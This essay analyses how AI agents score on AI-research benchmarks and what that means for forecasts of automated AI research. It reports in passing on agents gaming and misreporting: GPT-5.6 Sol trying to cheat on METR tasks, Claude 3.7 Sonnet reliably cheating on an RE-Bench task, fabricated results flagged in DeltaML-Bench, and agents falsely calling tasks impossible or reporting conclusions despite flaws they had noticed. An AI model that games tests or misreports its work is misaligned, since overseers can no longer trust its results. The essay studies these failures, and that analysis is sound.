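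A rise of 28 points on 41 bugs is unlikely to be chance, but the two scores may not be fully comparable. Astra's 78.05% is 32 out of 41, while 50.5% doesn't correspond to a whole number of bugs, so OpenAI may have combined repeated runs or given partial credit differently for the two models. OpenAI describes the same 41 bugs both times but doesn't specify the scaffold or the time limit, so those may have changed too.

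OpenAI added results for the other two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, on 22 September. Both scored slightly lower than their GPT-5.6 predecessors. A trend line through each generation's best model would not show these declines.

OpenAI also made very rough estimates of how long each bug would have taken an experienced researcher, and found that GPT-5.5 was less reliable on the bugs that would have taken longer. The product model predicts this pattern if those bugs involve more steps that can go wrong. An answer passed if it would have got a stuck researcher moving again, even if it only partly explained the cause or the fix, so the share of bugs that GPT-5.5 could have fixed completely on its own was probably lower than its pass rate.

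### Problems that cost a team more than a day

OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA) contains 20 research and engineering problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. Some affected the outcome of large training runs or product launches. A problem might be an unexplained drop in performance or a strange pattern in the measurements from a training run. The agent receives the code and the files the run produced, and has to identify and explain the root cause.

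In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex performed about as well as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) scored 5.8%, the highest of the three models in the comparison OpenAI published in April 2026. Each problem is worth five percentage points, so this score is probably an average over several runs, with slightly more than one problem solved per run.

OPQA isn't an end-to-end test of research either, because the agent only has to diagnose the problem, not fix the code, repeat the training run and show that the problem is gone. In both OPQA and the debugging test, the agent has to find the cause of a real failure. The best scores in April 2026 were 5.8% on OPQA and 50.5% on the debugging test, so success seems to fall quickly as the problems get harder.

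Some of that difference came from faults in OPQA. OpenAI reviewed the problems and found that agents could not have solved some of them under the test conditions, but it doesn't say how many. If half were impossible, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 11.6% on the rest. Its score on the solvable problems would match GPT-5.5's 50.5% on debugging only if just two or three of the 20 were solvable. Faulty problems therefore probably don't explain most of the difference, though stricter grading might explain some of it.

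### Why OpenAI changed its tests

OpenAI said it updated its tests in July 2026 because Monorepo-Bench was close to saturation, OPQA's impossible problems made its results hard to interpret, and newer models could attempt more realistic, end-to-end tasks. It kept the debugging test, revised MLE-bench and added three tests. PaperBench-10 was already missing from the tests in the April card.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Models with results |
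|---|---|---|
| OpenAI PRs | Reproduce an employee's code change | GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Monorepo-Bench | Make a specified change in a large repository | GPT-5.5 |
| OPQA | Explain a problem that cost a team over a day | GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.5 |
| Research debugging | Find and resolve a real bug in an experiment | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 |
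| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Turn a raw model into one that does well on a benchmark | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra |

The change removed the test of routine code writing and the test with the hardest diagnoses at the same time, though it makes sense for a company that wants to know what its newest model can do. If OPQA scores had risen from about 6% to 50% while Monorepo-Bench scores stayed near the maximum, the gap between them would have narrowed by every measure. Without later scores on both tests, no one outside OpenAI can tell whether this happened.

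OpenAI could have linked the two sets of tests by removing the impossible OPQA problems and running GPT-5.6 Sol on the rest. It did run GPT-5.5 on several of the new tests, so those tests have a short series of results from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. For these tests, OpenAI charts each model's performance at different levels of reasoning effort instead of reporting a single score. This makes it easier to see how much an improvement depends on extra thinking, but harder to state the trend as a number.

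In KernelGen 1P, the agent writes and speeds up kernels, the low-level programs that do a chip's calculations. It has to understand unfamiliar hardware, fix incorrect results and beat a baseline speed without shortcuts such as doing the work on a different processor. OpenAI reports strong results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Training a small model faster

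The NanoGPT test gives the agent one H100 GPU and a program that trains a small language model. The agent has to change the program so that the model reaches a target accuracy in less time. This requires finding out what slows the training down, trying changes to the code and settings, and checking that the model still reaches the target. The test covers more of the research process than a pull request does, because the agent gets credit only for a measured improvement.

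OpenAI calculates the score from the original training time and the new one:

score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

The score ranges from 0, which means the agent made no improvement, to 1, which would require training to take no time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it takes 27.62% of the baseline time and is about 3.6 times as fast.

This formula makes later progress look smaller than earlier progress. Doubling the speed raises the score from 0 to 50%, doubling it again adds 25 points, and a third doubling adds 12.5. A model twice as fast as the best human solution would score 86%, only 14 points more than that solution.

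On the NanoGPT test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the cheaper model in the same family, did substantially better than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol. OpenAI warns that the test uses a small training setup and doesn't show whether a model could design and run the training of a leading model. That work includes deciding which ideas to test at small scale before spending money on a large run, but the NanoGPT test sets the goal in advance.

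As with the Kaggle competitions, memory may also have helped the agents, because OpenAI's card links to a November 2024 entry in a public collection of record-setting training runs. An agent that recalls a known trick and gets it to work has done useful engineering but hasn't shown that it could have discovered the trick.

### Designing a training method

In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent makes more decisions itself. It starts with a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or solve problems. The agent has five hours, one H100 GPU, internet access and a collection of datasets. It has to choose or create training data, pick a training method, run the training, and use intermediate results to decide what to try next.

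OpenAI uses 12 combinations of three small base models and four benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics, school mathematics, Python programming and software tool use. The full version of PostTrainBench has more combinations and allows ten hours for each.

The score compares the agent's trained model with the base model and with a reference model that has already had instruction training:

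score = (agent's model − base model) / (reference model − base model)

Suppose the base model gets 20% on a benchmark, the reference model gets 70% and the agent's model gets 45%. The agent's model is halfway between the other two, so the agent scores 0.5. The score is 0 if the agent's model does no better than the base model, and 1 if it matches or beats the reference model. A language model checks each attempt for cheating, such as training on the benchmark's own questions, and any attempt it flags scores 0.

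A score of 1 would not mean that the agent could replace the team that made the reference model. Developers usually train such a model to do well at many things, while the agent only has to improve on one known benchmark. On the other hand, the agent has only five hours and one GPU.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were better than GPT-5.5 at preparing training data and at carrying out experiments in the time available. However, they often relied on a few familiar strategies and could not yet reliably design and carry out a full training method for different models and goals. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.6 and earlier models sometimes focused too narrowly on the evaluation, which lowered their scores. OpenAI also considers this a poor research decision.

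These results are probably the best evidence from OpenAI's tests of how doing research differs from writing and running an experiment. The agents could carry out a plan, but the plans they chose were often unimaginative. OpenAI drew this conclusion about GPT-5.6 and didn't say in the September card whether GPT-6 Astra has the same problem.

### When a model first reached the High threshold

OpenAI's overall judgement of its models changed between September and November 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on debugging, still below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't meet it.

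If OpenAI still defines High as it did in April, it now considers one of its models equivalent to a strong mid-career research engineer. Its models reached that level at least four months after nearly saturating Monorepo-Bench, the pull-request test. A forecaster who treated that test as a measure of the whole job would have predicted this level too early, though only by months.

OpenAI's High rating is stronger evidence of progress than any single test, because OpenAI had reasons to avoid a rating that brings closer attention and calls for stronger safeguards. But OpenAI was still judging its own model, and a research engineer's job isn't the same as a complete research project, which also requires choosing the question and deciding whether the answer is right.

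Outside checks are rare. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its July launch and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development. The model tried to cheat unusually often on METR's own software tasks, so METR based its judgment partly on other test results and on incident reports that OpenAI shared.

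### Anthropic's measurements and OpenAI's interventions

Anthropic has published two measures that rose sharply. In the first, its models try to make training code run faster. By Anthropic's own measurements, the speed-up grew from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026.

On OpenAI's NanoGPT scale, a 3-fold speed-up would score 67% and a 52-fold speed-up 98%, so the same progress can be reported as a 17-fold increase or a rise of 31 points. The 52-fold speed-up also can't be compared with the best human result on NanoGPT, which is 3.6 times as fast as its baseline, because the companies started from different code. Slow code leaves much more room for improvement than code that experts have already optimised.

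Speed-up tasks also suit agents because an agent can time the program after every change and see immediately whether the change helped. A researcher has no such measurement when trying to work out why a model behaves oddly or which idea deserves a month of work.

Anthropic's second measure, the R&D Automation Index, uses ordinary work instead of a test to estimate how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and people still supervised what Claude led. The tasks aren't fixed, so the share could also have risen because staff learned which work to give Claude, or because the company started doing more of the work Claude does well.

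In September 2026, OpenAI reported that people had to intervene in over half of its successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, according to Help Net Security. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of the successful tasks alone, and their share of all such tasks must have been lower still, because the figure excludes failures. If agents succeeded at 80% of the tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 40% without help.

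The two companies' figures are compatible. Claude can lead work that a person corrects several times, and a researcher may still have saved most of a day on a task that needed one correction. But only work completed without intervention corresponds to an end-to-end score, so the share of work led by Claude could rise quickly while that score rose slowly.

### A comparison from cybersecurity

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cybersecurity risks, has tested successive OpenAI models both on tasks that require a single skill and on scenarios with many stages. This is the kind of series that is missing for AI research. OpenAI publishes the results in its system cards. The table gives average success rates, with the single-skill tasks in three groups.

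| Model | Group A | Group B | Group C | Multi-stage scenarios | Scenarios solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | 79% | 80% | 49% | 0% | none |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 98% | 92% | 54% | 26% | 7 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 98% | 91% | 56% | 28% | 7 of 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% | 9 of 10 |

For groups A and B, the average single-skill score was about 80 points above the multi-stage score in December 2025 and 41 points above it in September 2026. The ratio of the multi-stage score to the single-skill score rose from zero to 0.59. The difference also narrows when group C is included, from 69 points to 25 if each group counts equally.

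The gap narrowed most between July and September, when the multi-stage score doubled and the scores for groups A and B rose by a few points. Part of the gain came from greater reliability. GPT-5.5 solved seven scenarios at least once and succeeded in about 41% of its attempts at them. Astra solved nine at least once and succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at them.

Multi-stage scenarios also test abilities that single-skill tasks mostly leave out, such as planning, keeping to constraints and recovering from errors. Astra may have improved at these, or small gains at each stage may have compounded, as the product model predicts. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each of 26 equally hard stages completes all of them 26% of the time, while one with a 98% chance does so 59% of the time. Single-skill scores that are already close to 100% can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

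The series has other limits. Irregular used ten scenarios for Astra instead of 11, although GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 27% on those ten, almost the same as before. The single-skill tasks are not stages of the scenarios, so the difference between the scores only approximates the gap. Cybersecurity tasks usually have a definite point of success that a program can check, which research often lacks.

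## Did the later gains come mainly from execution?

Better execution probably explains most of the progress on reproducing results from existing code, but it explains much less of the progress on tasks where the agent has to beat an existing result. By mid-2026, agents could do all the engineering for two research projects and still write papers that experts firmly rejected. No one appears to have scored successive models at every stage of the same research tasks, so no one can say exactly how much each stage contributed to the gains.

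### Dividing a gain among stages

If end-to-end success is the product of the success rates at each stage, its growth is the product of the growth at each stage. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

log(growth of the whole) = log(growth of code) + log(growth of execution) + log(growth of conclusions)

A stage's share of the gain is its logarithm divided by the total. The table shows an invented example with three stages.

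| Stage | Earlier model | Later model | Growth | Logarithm | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 50% | 80% | 1.6 times | 0.47 | 27% |
| Execution | 30% | 90% | 3 times | 1.10 | 63% |
| Conclusions | 50% | 60% | 1.2 times | 0.18 | 10% |
| Whole task | 7.5% | 43.2% | 5.76 times | 1.75 | 100% |

Execution accounts for 63% of the logarithmic gain, whatever the order of the improvements. Its contribution in percentage points depends on that order. If execution improved first, it would add 15 points, taking success from 7.5% to 22.5%. If it improved last, it would add almost 29 points, taking success from 14.4% to 43.2%.

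These shares measure past progress and don't show where the remaining failures are. In the example, perfect execution would raise the later model's success rate from 43% to only 48%, while perfect conclusions would raise it to 72%.

### Which published scores can be used

The calculation is exact only if each stage's score is measured only on attempts that succeeded at all earlier stages. Suppose an agent writes correct code half the time. Its wrong code is simple and always runs, but its correct code runs only 60% of the time. The overall execution score is 80%, but the calculation should use 60%. If a later model's correct code runs 90% of the time and nothing else changes, the overall score rises only from 80% to 95%, which understates the improvement from 60% to 90%.

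Some published stage scores look like a sequence but don't meet this condition. In *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), agents set up the software for research repositories. The best success rates were 93.2% for getting the software to recognise the GPU, 58.6% for running a minimal test on a CPU, and 37.5% for running the repository's program on several GPUs. An agent can evidently pass the GPU check without passing the CPU test, and each rate covers only the repositories to which the check applies. The scores still show that an installation that looks correct often fails when the agent runs the actual program.

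An agent can't win a medal on MLE-bench without a valid submission, so its medal rate is the share of attempts that produce a valid submission multiplied by the share of valid submissions that win a medal. Between o1-preview in October 2024 and Pro² Agent's 24-hour run in 2026, more frequent valid submissions account for 13% of the increase in the medal rate, measured on a log scale. The other 87% comes from a larger share of valid submissions winning medals, which may partly reflect better execution.

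On CORE-Bench, by contrast, the gain came mainly from execution. Even if Claude Opus 4.5 reads output perfectly, better reading explains at most 40% of its gain over GPT-4o on the Hard level, measured on a log scale. Installing and running the code accounts for at least 60%. The scaffold changed in both comparisons, so neither split isolates the model's contribution.

### Experiments that run but don't beat the baseline

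ResearchGym (February 2026) separates running experiments from getting a better result. Garikaparthi and colleagues had GPT-5 (August 2025) attempt each of five research tasks three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. They installed most software beforehand so that missing libraries wouldn't be mistaken for poor research.

| Measure | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|
| Tool calls that returned no error | 84.9% (83–87% depending on the task) |
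| Runs with a valid result on the main subtask | 12 of 15 |
| Subtasks with a valid result | 26.5% |
| Runs that beat the baseline on the main subtask | 1 of 15 |

The tool-call rate isn't a score for the execution stage. An agent can retry failed commands, so it can still finish with a 15% error rate. A command can also succeed while the experiment fails. In one of the additional runs with Claude Code, training had crashed, but the agent checked the log at least six times over eight hours and assumed the computer was slow to write new lines. Each check would count as a successful tool call.

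On the main subtask, GPT-5 produced a valid result in 12 of 15 runs, and one of those 12 (about 8%) beat the baseline. If all 15 runs had produced valid results and the same share had won, the expected number of wins would have risen only from 1 to 1.25. So failure to produce a valid result was not the main reason that GPT-5 rarely beat the baseline. It did limit how much of each project GPT-5 completed, since almost three-quarters of the subtasks had no valid result.

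In the one winning run, the task was to explain which parts of a time series had led a model to its prediction. GPT-5 scored 0.589 on one of the two main measures, compared with 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the published method that Garikaparthi and colleagues had withheld.

The researchers also gave GPT-5 a short description of the withheld method to test whether it mainly lacked good ideas. In continual learning, where a model has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones, GPT-5 reached 78.5% accuracy with this hint, compared with 80.4% in its best run without it and 86.75% for the baseline. The hint helped more on a task that involved splitting materials-science text into tokens, but the score was still below the baseline. On a reinforcement learning task, GPT-5 described the method correctly, but its program never generated the synthetic data the method needed.

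Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution was a bigger obstacle than ideas. By execution they mean not only getting code to run but also implementing a method well and evaluating it with discipline. GPT-5 also had trouble with ideas. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, every method combined the same two standard techniques, often under a new name.

### Two unpublished research questions

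In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on questions whose answers weren't yet public. They asked an agent to write a paper on the central question of each of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The researchers who wrote each submission, and had spent months on its question, then graded the agent's paper in the role of conference reviewers.

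The first question was whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second was how to detect, without the right answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) worked on both questions in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and web access.

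The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in OpenClaw, which Kirgis and colleagues fixed. The researchers also extended the deadline by a day (included in the six days) and asked the agents to write more clearly. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

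The original authors rejected both papers. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the paper on tabular data 1 out of 6 (strong reject), for several reasons:

- **Data:** In the personas project, the agent used a small training set and traits that seemed hand-picked. In the tabular project, it relied mostly on artificial changes to the data.
- **Reasoning:** The tabular agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap".
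- **Contribution:** The reviewers thought the papers built mainly on earlier work and would interest few researchers.
- **Writing:** Both papers were dense and made it hard to tell which findings mattered.

The reviewers found a few minor results interesting, and they thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The main problems came later, when those hypotheses failed. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tabular agent tried and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had about 110 hours left before the original deadline.

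The agents also got AI reviews of their drafts, which identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats or narrowing their claims, when they needed to design better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring problems: poor judgment about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to design flaws, failure to back out of dead ends, poor use of time and money, and forgetting instructions. For example, both of the agents' papers exceeded the page limit, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

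To check whether OpenClaw was responsible, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol did better in finding a dataset with real changes on which to test its detector, but its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. It also mismanaged its budget, in the opposite way from Opus. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing the best one at scale or writing the paper.

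Two cases are very little evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent with a 78% chance of success would still be rejected both times about one time in 20, and an agent with a 30% chance, the median forecast in the survey, would be rejected both times about half the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. No human researcher attempted either question in six days, so we don't know how well a person would have done.

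Choosing the questions and reading the logs also involved judgment, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Still, the scores were far from acceptance, and the logs show specific mistakes that don't depend on a reviewer's taste. The two cases are good evidence that successful engineering isn't enough, but weak evidence about how common this kind of failure is.

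Agents may already do better in theoretical work. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make useful progress. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Within weeks, the groups produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimate that a full review would take months. They claim only that the work is worth reviewing, which is a lower standard than acceptance at a leading conference. They fairly point out that later models may overcome a limitation measured in an earlier one.

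### How much could come from scaffolds

A better scaffold can produce gains that look like those from a new generation of models. In *DeltaML-Bench* (August 2026), Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney gave agents the paper, code, data and baseline score for each of 48 published machine learning projects. A run succeeded if the agent improved on the baseline. They tested two models from 2025 in two scaffolds: Modular, a standard tool-using loop, and ARG, which has the model search through several possible solutions and reflect on failed attempts.

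| Model | Scaffold | Success, four 6-hour runs per task | Success, two 12-hour runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Modular | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Modular | 24.5% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% |

With six hours per run, ARG more than tripled GPT-5's success rate. Claude did better than GPT-5 in Modular but worse in ARG.

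These results don't show which stage ARG improved, because Moukpe and colleagues did not test its debugging, search and memory separately. GPT-5 may have fixed more broken programs, tried better changes, or both. Part of the difference may come from disqualified runs, because the benchmark gives no credit for results found to be fabricated. The auditors flagged 10.9% of GPT-5's six-hour runs in Modular and none in ARG. Even if every flagged run would otherwise have succeeded, disqualification would explain only about 11 of the 24.5 points.

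The gains were also uneven. Across the eight combinations of model, scaffold and time limit, the five tasks with the largest gains accounted for 58.0% to 97.8% of the total improvement over the baselines. In six of the eight, the median task showed no improvement. GPT-5 in ARG beat the baselines by an average of 10.3% in the six-hour runs, but that average depends heavily on a few large successes.

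### How much could come from persistence

Another possibility is that newer agents do better because they keep working for longer. Early agents gave up too soon, as the PaperBench logs showed. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tested agents on astrophysics papers, agents often stopped early and wrongly claimed that a task was impossible or needed too much compute. The problem had not completely gone away by 2026. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the people who ran GPT-5.5 on PostTrainBench had to prompt it to continue whenever it stopped before its time was up.

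Long runs can seem to do worse than short ones because hard tasks take longer. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 coding agent runs. Longer runs failed more often overall, but less often once the analysis accounted for task difficulty. This fits the idea that persistence helps, although the evidence comes from software engineering and doesn't prove that the extra work caused the success.

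On research tasks, more time has helped only when the agent had a good use for it. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave GPT-5's best run on each ResearchGym task another 12 hours and another $10. The results did not improve, and the agent spent much of the time on retries. GPT-5's performance generally levelled off after about nine hours.

Moukpe and colleagues found a more mixed pattern. GPT-5 succeeded more often in ARG with the longer time limit, but the share of tasks it solved at least once fell from 62.5% to 56.2% because it had two attempts per task instead of four. In the six-hour runs, it succeeded far more often in ARG than in Modular despite using less time, an average of 2.4 hours compared with 4.2, so persistence can't explain ARG's advantage.

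Kirgis and colleagues similarly doubt that a longer deadline would have fixed the agents' two papers, because the agents already had time to try another approach and didn't. Extra reasoning helped. In trial runs without it, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature, wrote much worse papers and finished within a few days. But the full runs still had most of the same research failures.

### Where older and newer models fail

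The best way to choose between these explanations would be to run older and newer models on the same research tasks in the same scaffold and compare the stage where each first fails. No one appears to have published such a comparison covering several generations of models.

ResearchGym comes closest to answering this question. It tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in Claude Code, and GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) in Codex. The share of subtasks with a valid result rose from 26.5% for GPT-5 to 43.2% for Opus 4.5 and 62.6% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The newer models did not improve as much at beating baselines. Opus 4.5's best result, on continual learning, was 98.5% of the published method's score, about the same as the baseline. On three of the five tasks, it had no valid result on the main subtask.

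We would expect this if the newer models had improved more at carrying out experiments than at finding better methods. But the newer models had twice as much time and money as GPT-5, and used different scaffolds. Garikaparthi and colleagues also report only one score per task for the newer models, so there is little evidence of how reliably either model would reach those scores.

*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) compares stronger and weaker models rather than older and newer ones. The weaker models mostly failed by repeating the same ineffective edits until they ran out of attempts. Frontier models avoided those loops but often finished with a score below the baseline. Code that the agents couldn't debug caused only a small fraction of the failures.

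Other benchmarks suggest a similar shift over time. In early 2025, Kon and colleagues found that missing or misconfigured software was a common problem on EXP-Bench. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to rediscover published machine learning findings without seeing the original experiments. One task was to find out how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in its input. The agents, which ran on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, failed mainly at planning the research and drawing conclusions, rather than at writing or running code.

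*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs by eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 research tasks from seven scientific fields. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An AI judge recorded 12,712 instances of failure and sorted them into 45 types. Seven of the types (16%) were about engineering, but they made up 7.9% of the instances. In 82.5% of runs, the agent noticed a serious flaw in its own work but did not fix it before reporting its conclusion.

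Fei and colleagues attribute these failures to the models because the same types appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. But their design can't separate the effects of the models from those of the scaffolds, because no model ran in more than one scaffold. Six ran only in Claude Code, and the other two each ran in a different scaffold. Fei and colleagues also didn't test whether a scaffold could solve the problem by rejecting a report until the agent had fixed the flaws it found.

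Failure counts are also a poor guide to which stage improved. An agent whose code crashes may never get far enough to draw a wrong conclusion. Suppose that execution success rises from 30% to 90% while half of all completed runs still end in a wrong conclusion. Wrong conclusions would rise from 15 to 45 per 100 runs, even though the agent had become no worse at interpreting results. If progress came mainly from execution, we would therefore expect judgment errors to make up a growing share of failures.

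Execution and judgment can also be hard to separate. If an agent repairs a program by changing the method under test, the run will look successful to anyone who checks only whether the code finished. In November 2026, Lin and colleagues reported results for seven models on the 75 tasks in ARE-bench. Depending on the model, 85.5% to 92.8% of failed runs included a correctness error, and many runs failed after meeting most of the requirements.

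## What does the trend imply for forecasts of automated AI research?

Recent progress has persuaded some forecasters that AI systems will be able to do AI research without people by the end of 2027, but test scores alone can't establish a date. A forecaster also has to estimate how much harder real research is than the tests, and how soon agents will master stages that benchmarks rarely score, such as choosing questions and judging results. Small changes in those estimates can move a forecast by years.

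### The benchmarks-and-gaps method

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explicitly included the difference between tests and real work in its forecast. It accompanied AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The definition covers coding experiments but not choosing them, so a superhuman coder isn't necessarily an automated researcher.

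The "benchmarks and gaps" method first predicts when agents will saturate a research benchmark, then adds time for each way real work is harder. The benchmark is METR's RE-Bench, which has seven engineering tasks such as writing training scripts and speeding up code. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two tasks, one because agents could succeed by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) reliably cheated. On the other five, the median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude scored about 0.6 in a scaffold that kept the best of several attempts.

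Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which they thought was about what the best human could achieve in eight hours. The S-shaped curve they fitted to the record scores reached 1.5 in 2026. They then estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close the remaining gaps. The table shows the median estimates from Lifland, Jurkovic and two professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

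| What the agent must also handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests to check the work | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
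| Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation draws each gap from a wide range and shortens the calendar time because AI speeds up research along the way, so the forecast isn't simply the saturation date plus this sum. In May 2025, Lifland moved his median for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to March 2030, largely because his revised model took better account of diminishing returns. The original code also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, which shifted the median by about nine months. In one example, it gave a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87.

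The third row of the table is closest to the difference between component and end-to-end scores, because an agent working on a whole project often has no test for checking its work. RE-Bench agents relied heavily on such a test, calling the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts.

Jurkovic's evidence for this row pointed to a larger gap than the three months he estimated. He thought picking the best of several scored attempts was worth four to eight months of progress, and that this was only about a third of the total effect of feedback. He also compared METR's tidier tasks with its messier ones, where agents were seven months behind on tasks over an hour and 15 months behind on shorter ones. He settled on three months because he expected agents that could handle month-long tasks to have already overcome much of the problem. The two papers that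 experts rejected in July 2026 suggest the problem was still serious for agents working for several days.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

Lifland and Jurkovic also tried a simpler method that extends the trend in METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of ten working years on tasks like METR's, and Jurkovic guessed 1.5 months.

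Ten working years is 20,000 hours, or about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. At 4.5 months per doubling, their median estimate, the doublings would take about six years, ending in 2031. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, they would take about three years, ending in 2028. Lifland thought these two patterns equally likely.

Later versions of the model have the same problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model, the successor to the 2025 forecast, because changing one assumption about whether the trend accelerates could move its date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Scores on existing tasks can't settle whether the trend will accelerate, because that question concerns tasks far longer than those in the tests.

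### Why 80% horizons are so short

Time horizons also offer a second way to measure why agents that do short tasks well fail at long ones. The philosopher Toby Ord's half-life model assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work. If h is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the product model with each minute of work as a stage. The chance of success is 80% when t is 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

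On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and a 6% failure rate on 27-minute tasks, but the actual failure rate was 20%. Opus 4.5 did worse than the half-life model predicts on short tasks but not on long ones.

One explanation is that an agent can't do some tasks, regardless of length, because they need an unfamiliar skill or contain a fault. Suppose an agent always fails 16% of the tasks at each length, and the half-life model holds for the rest. The ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would then be 0.09, the same as for Opus 4.5. If this explanation is right, making the agent more persistent on long tasks would not raise its 80% horizon much. The agent would have to learn to do the kinds of task that it currently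 fails at any length.

The available ratios of 80% to 50% horizons don't show a clear trend. Lifland and Jurkovic cite METR's first report, from early 2025, which found that moving from 50% to 80% success cut the horizon fivefold, a ratio of 0.2. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The Decoder reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for the same model, so its ratio is at most 0.25. The ratio may have dropped with Opus 4.5 and then partly recovered, or the differences may be noise.

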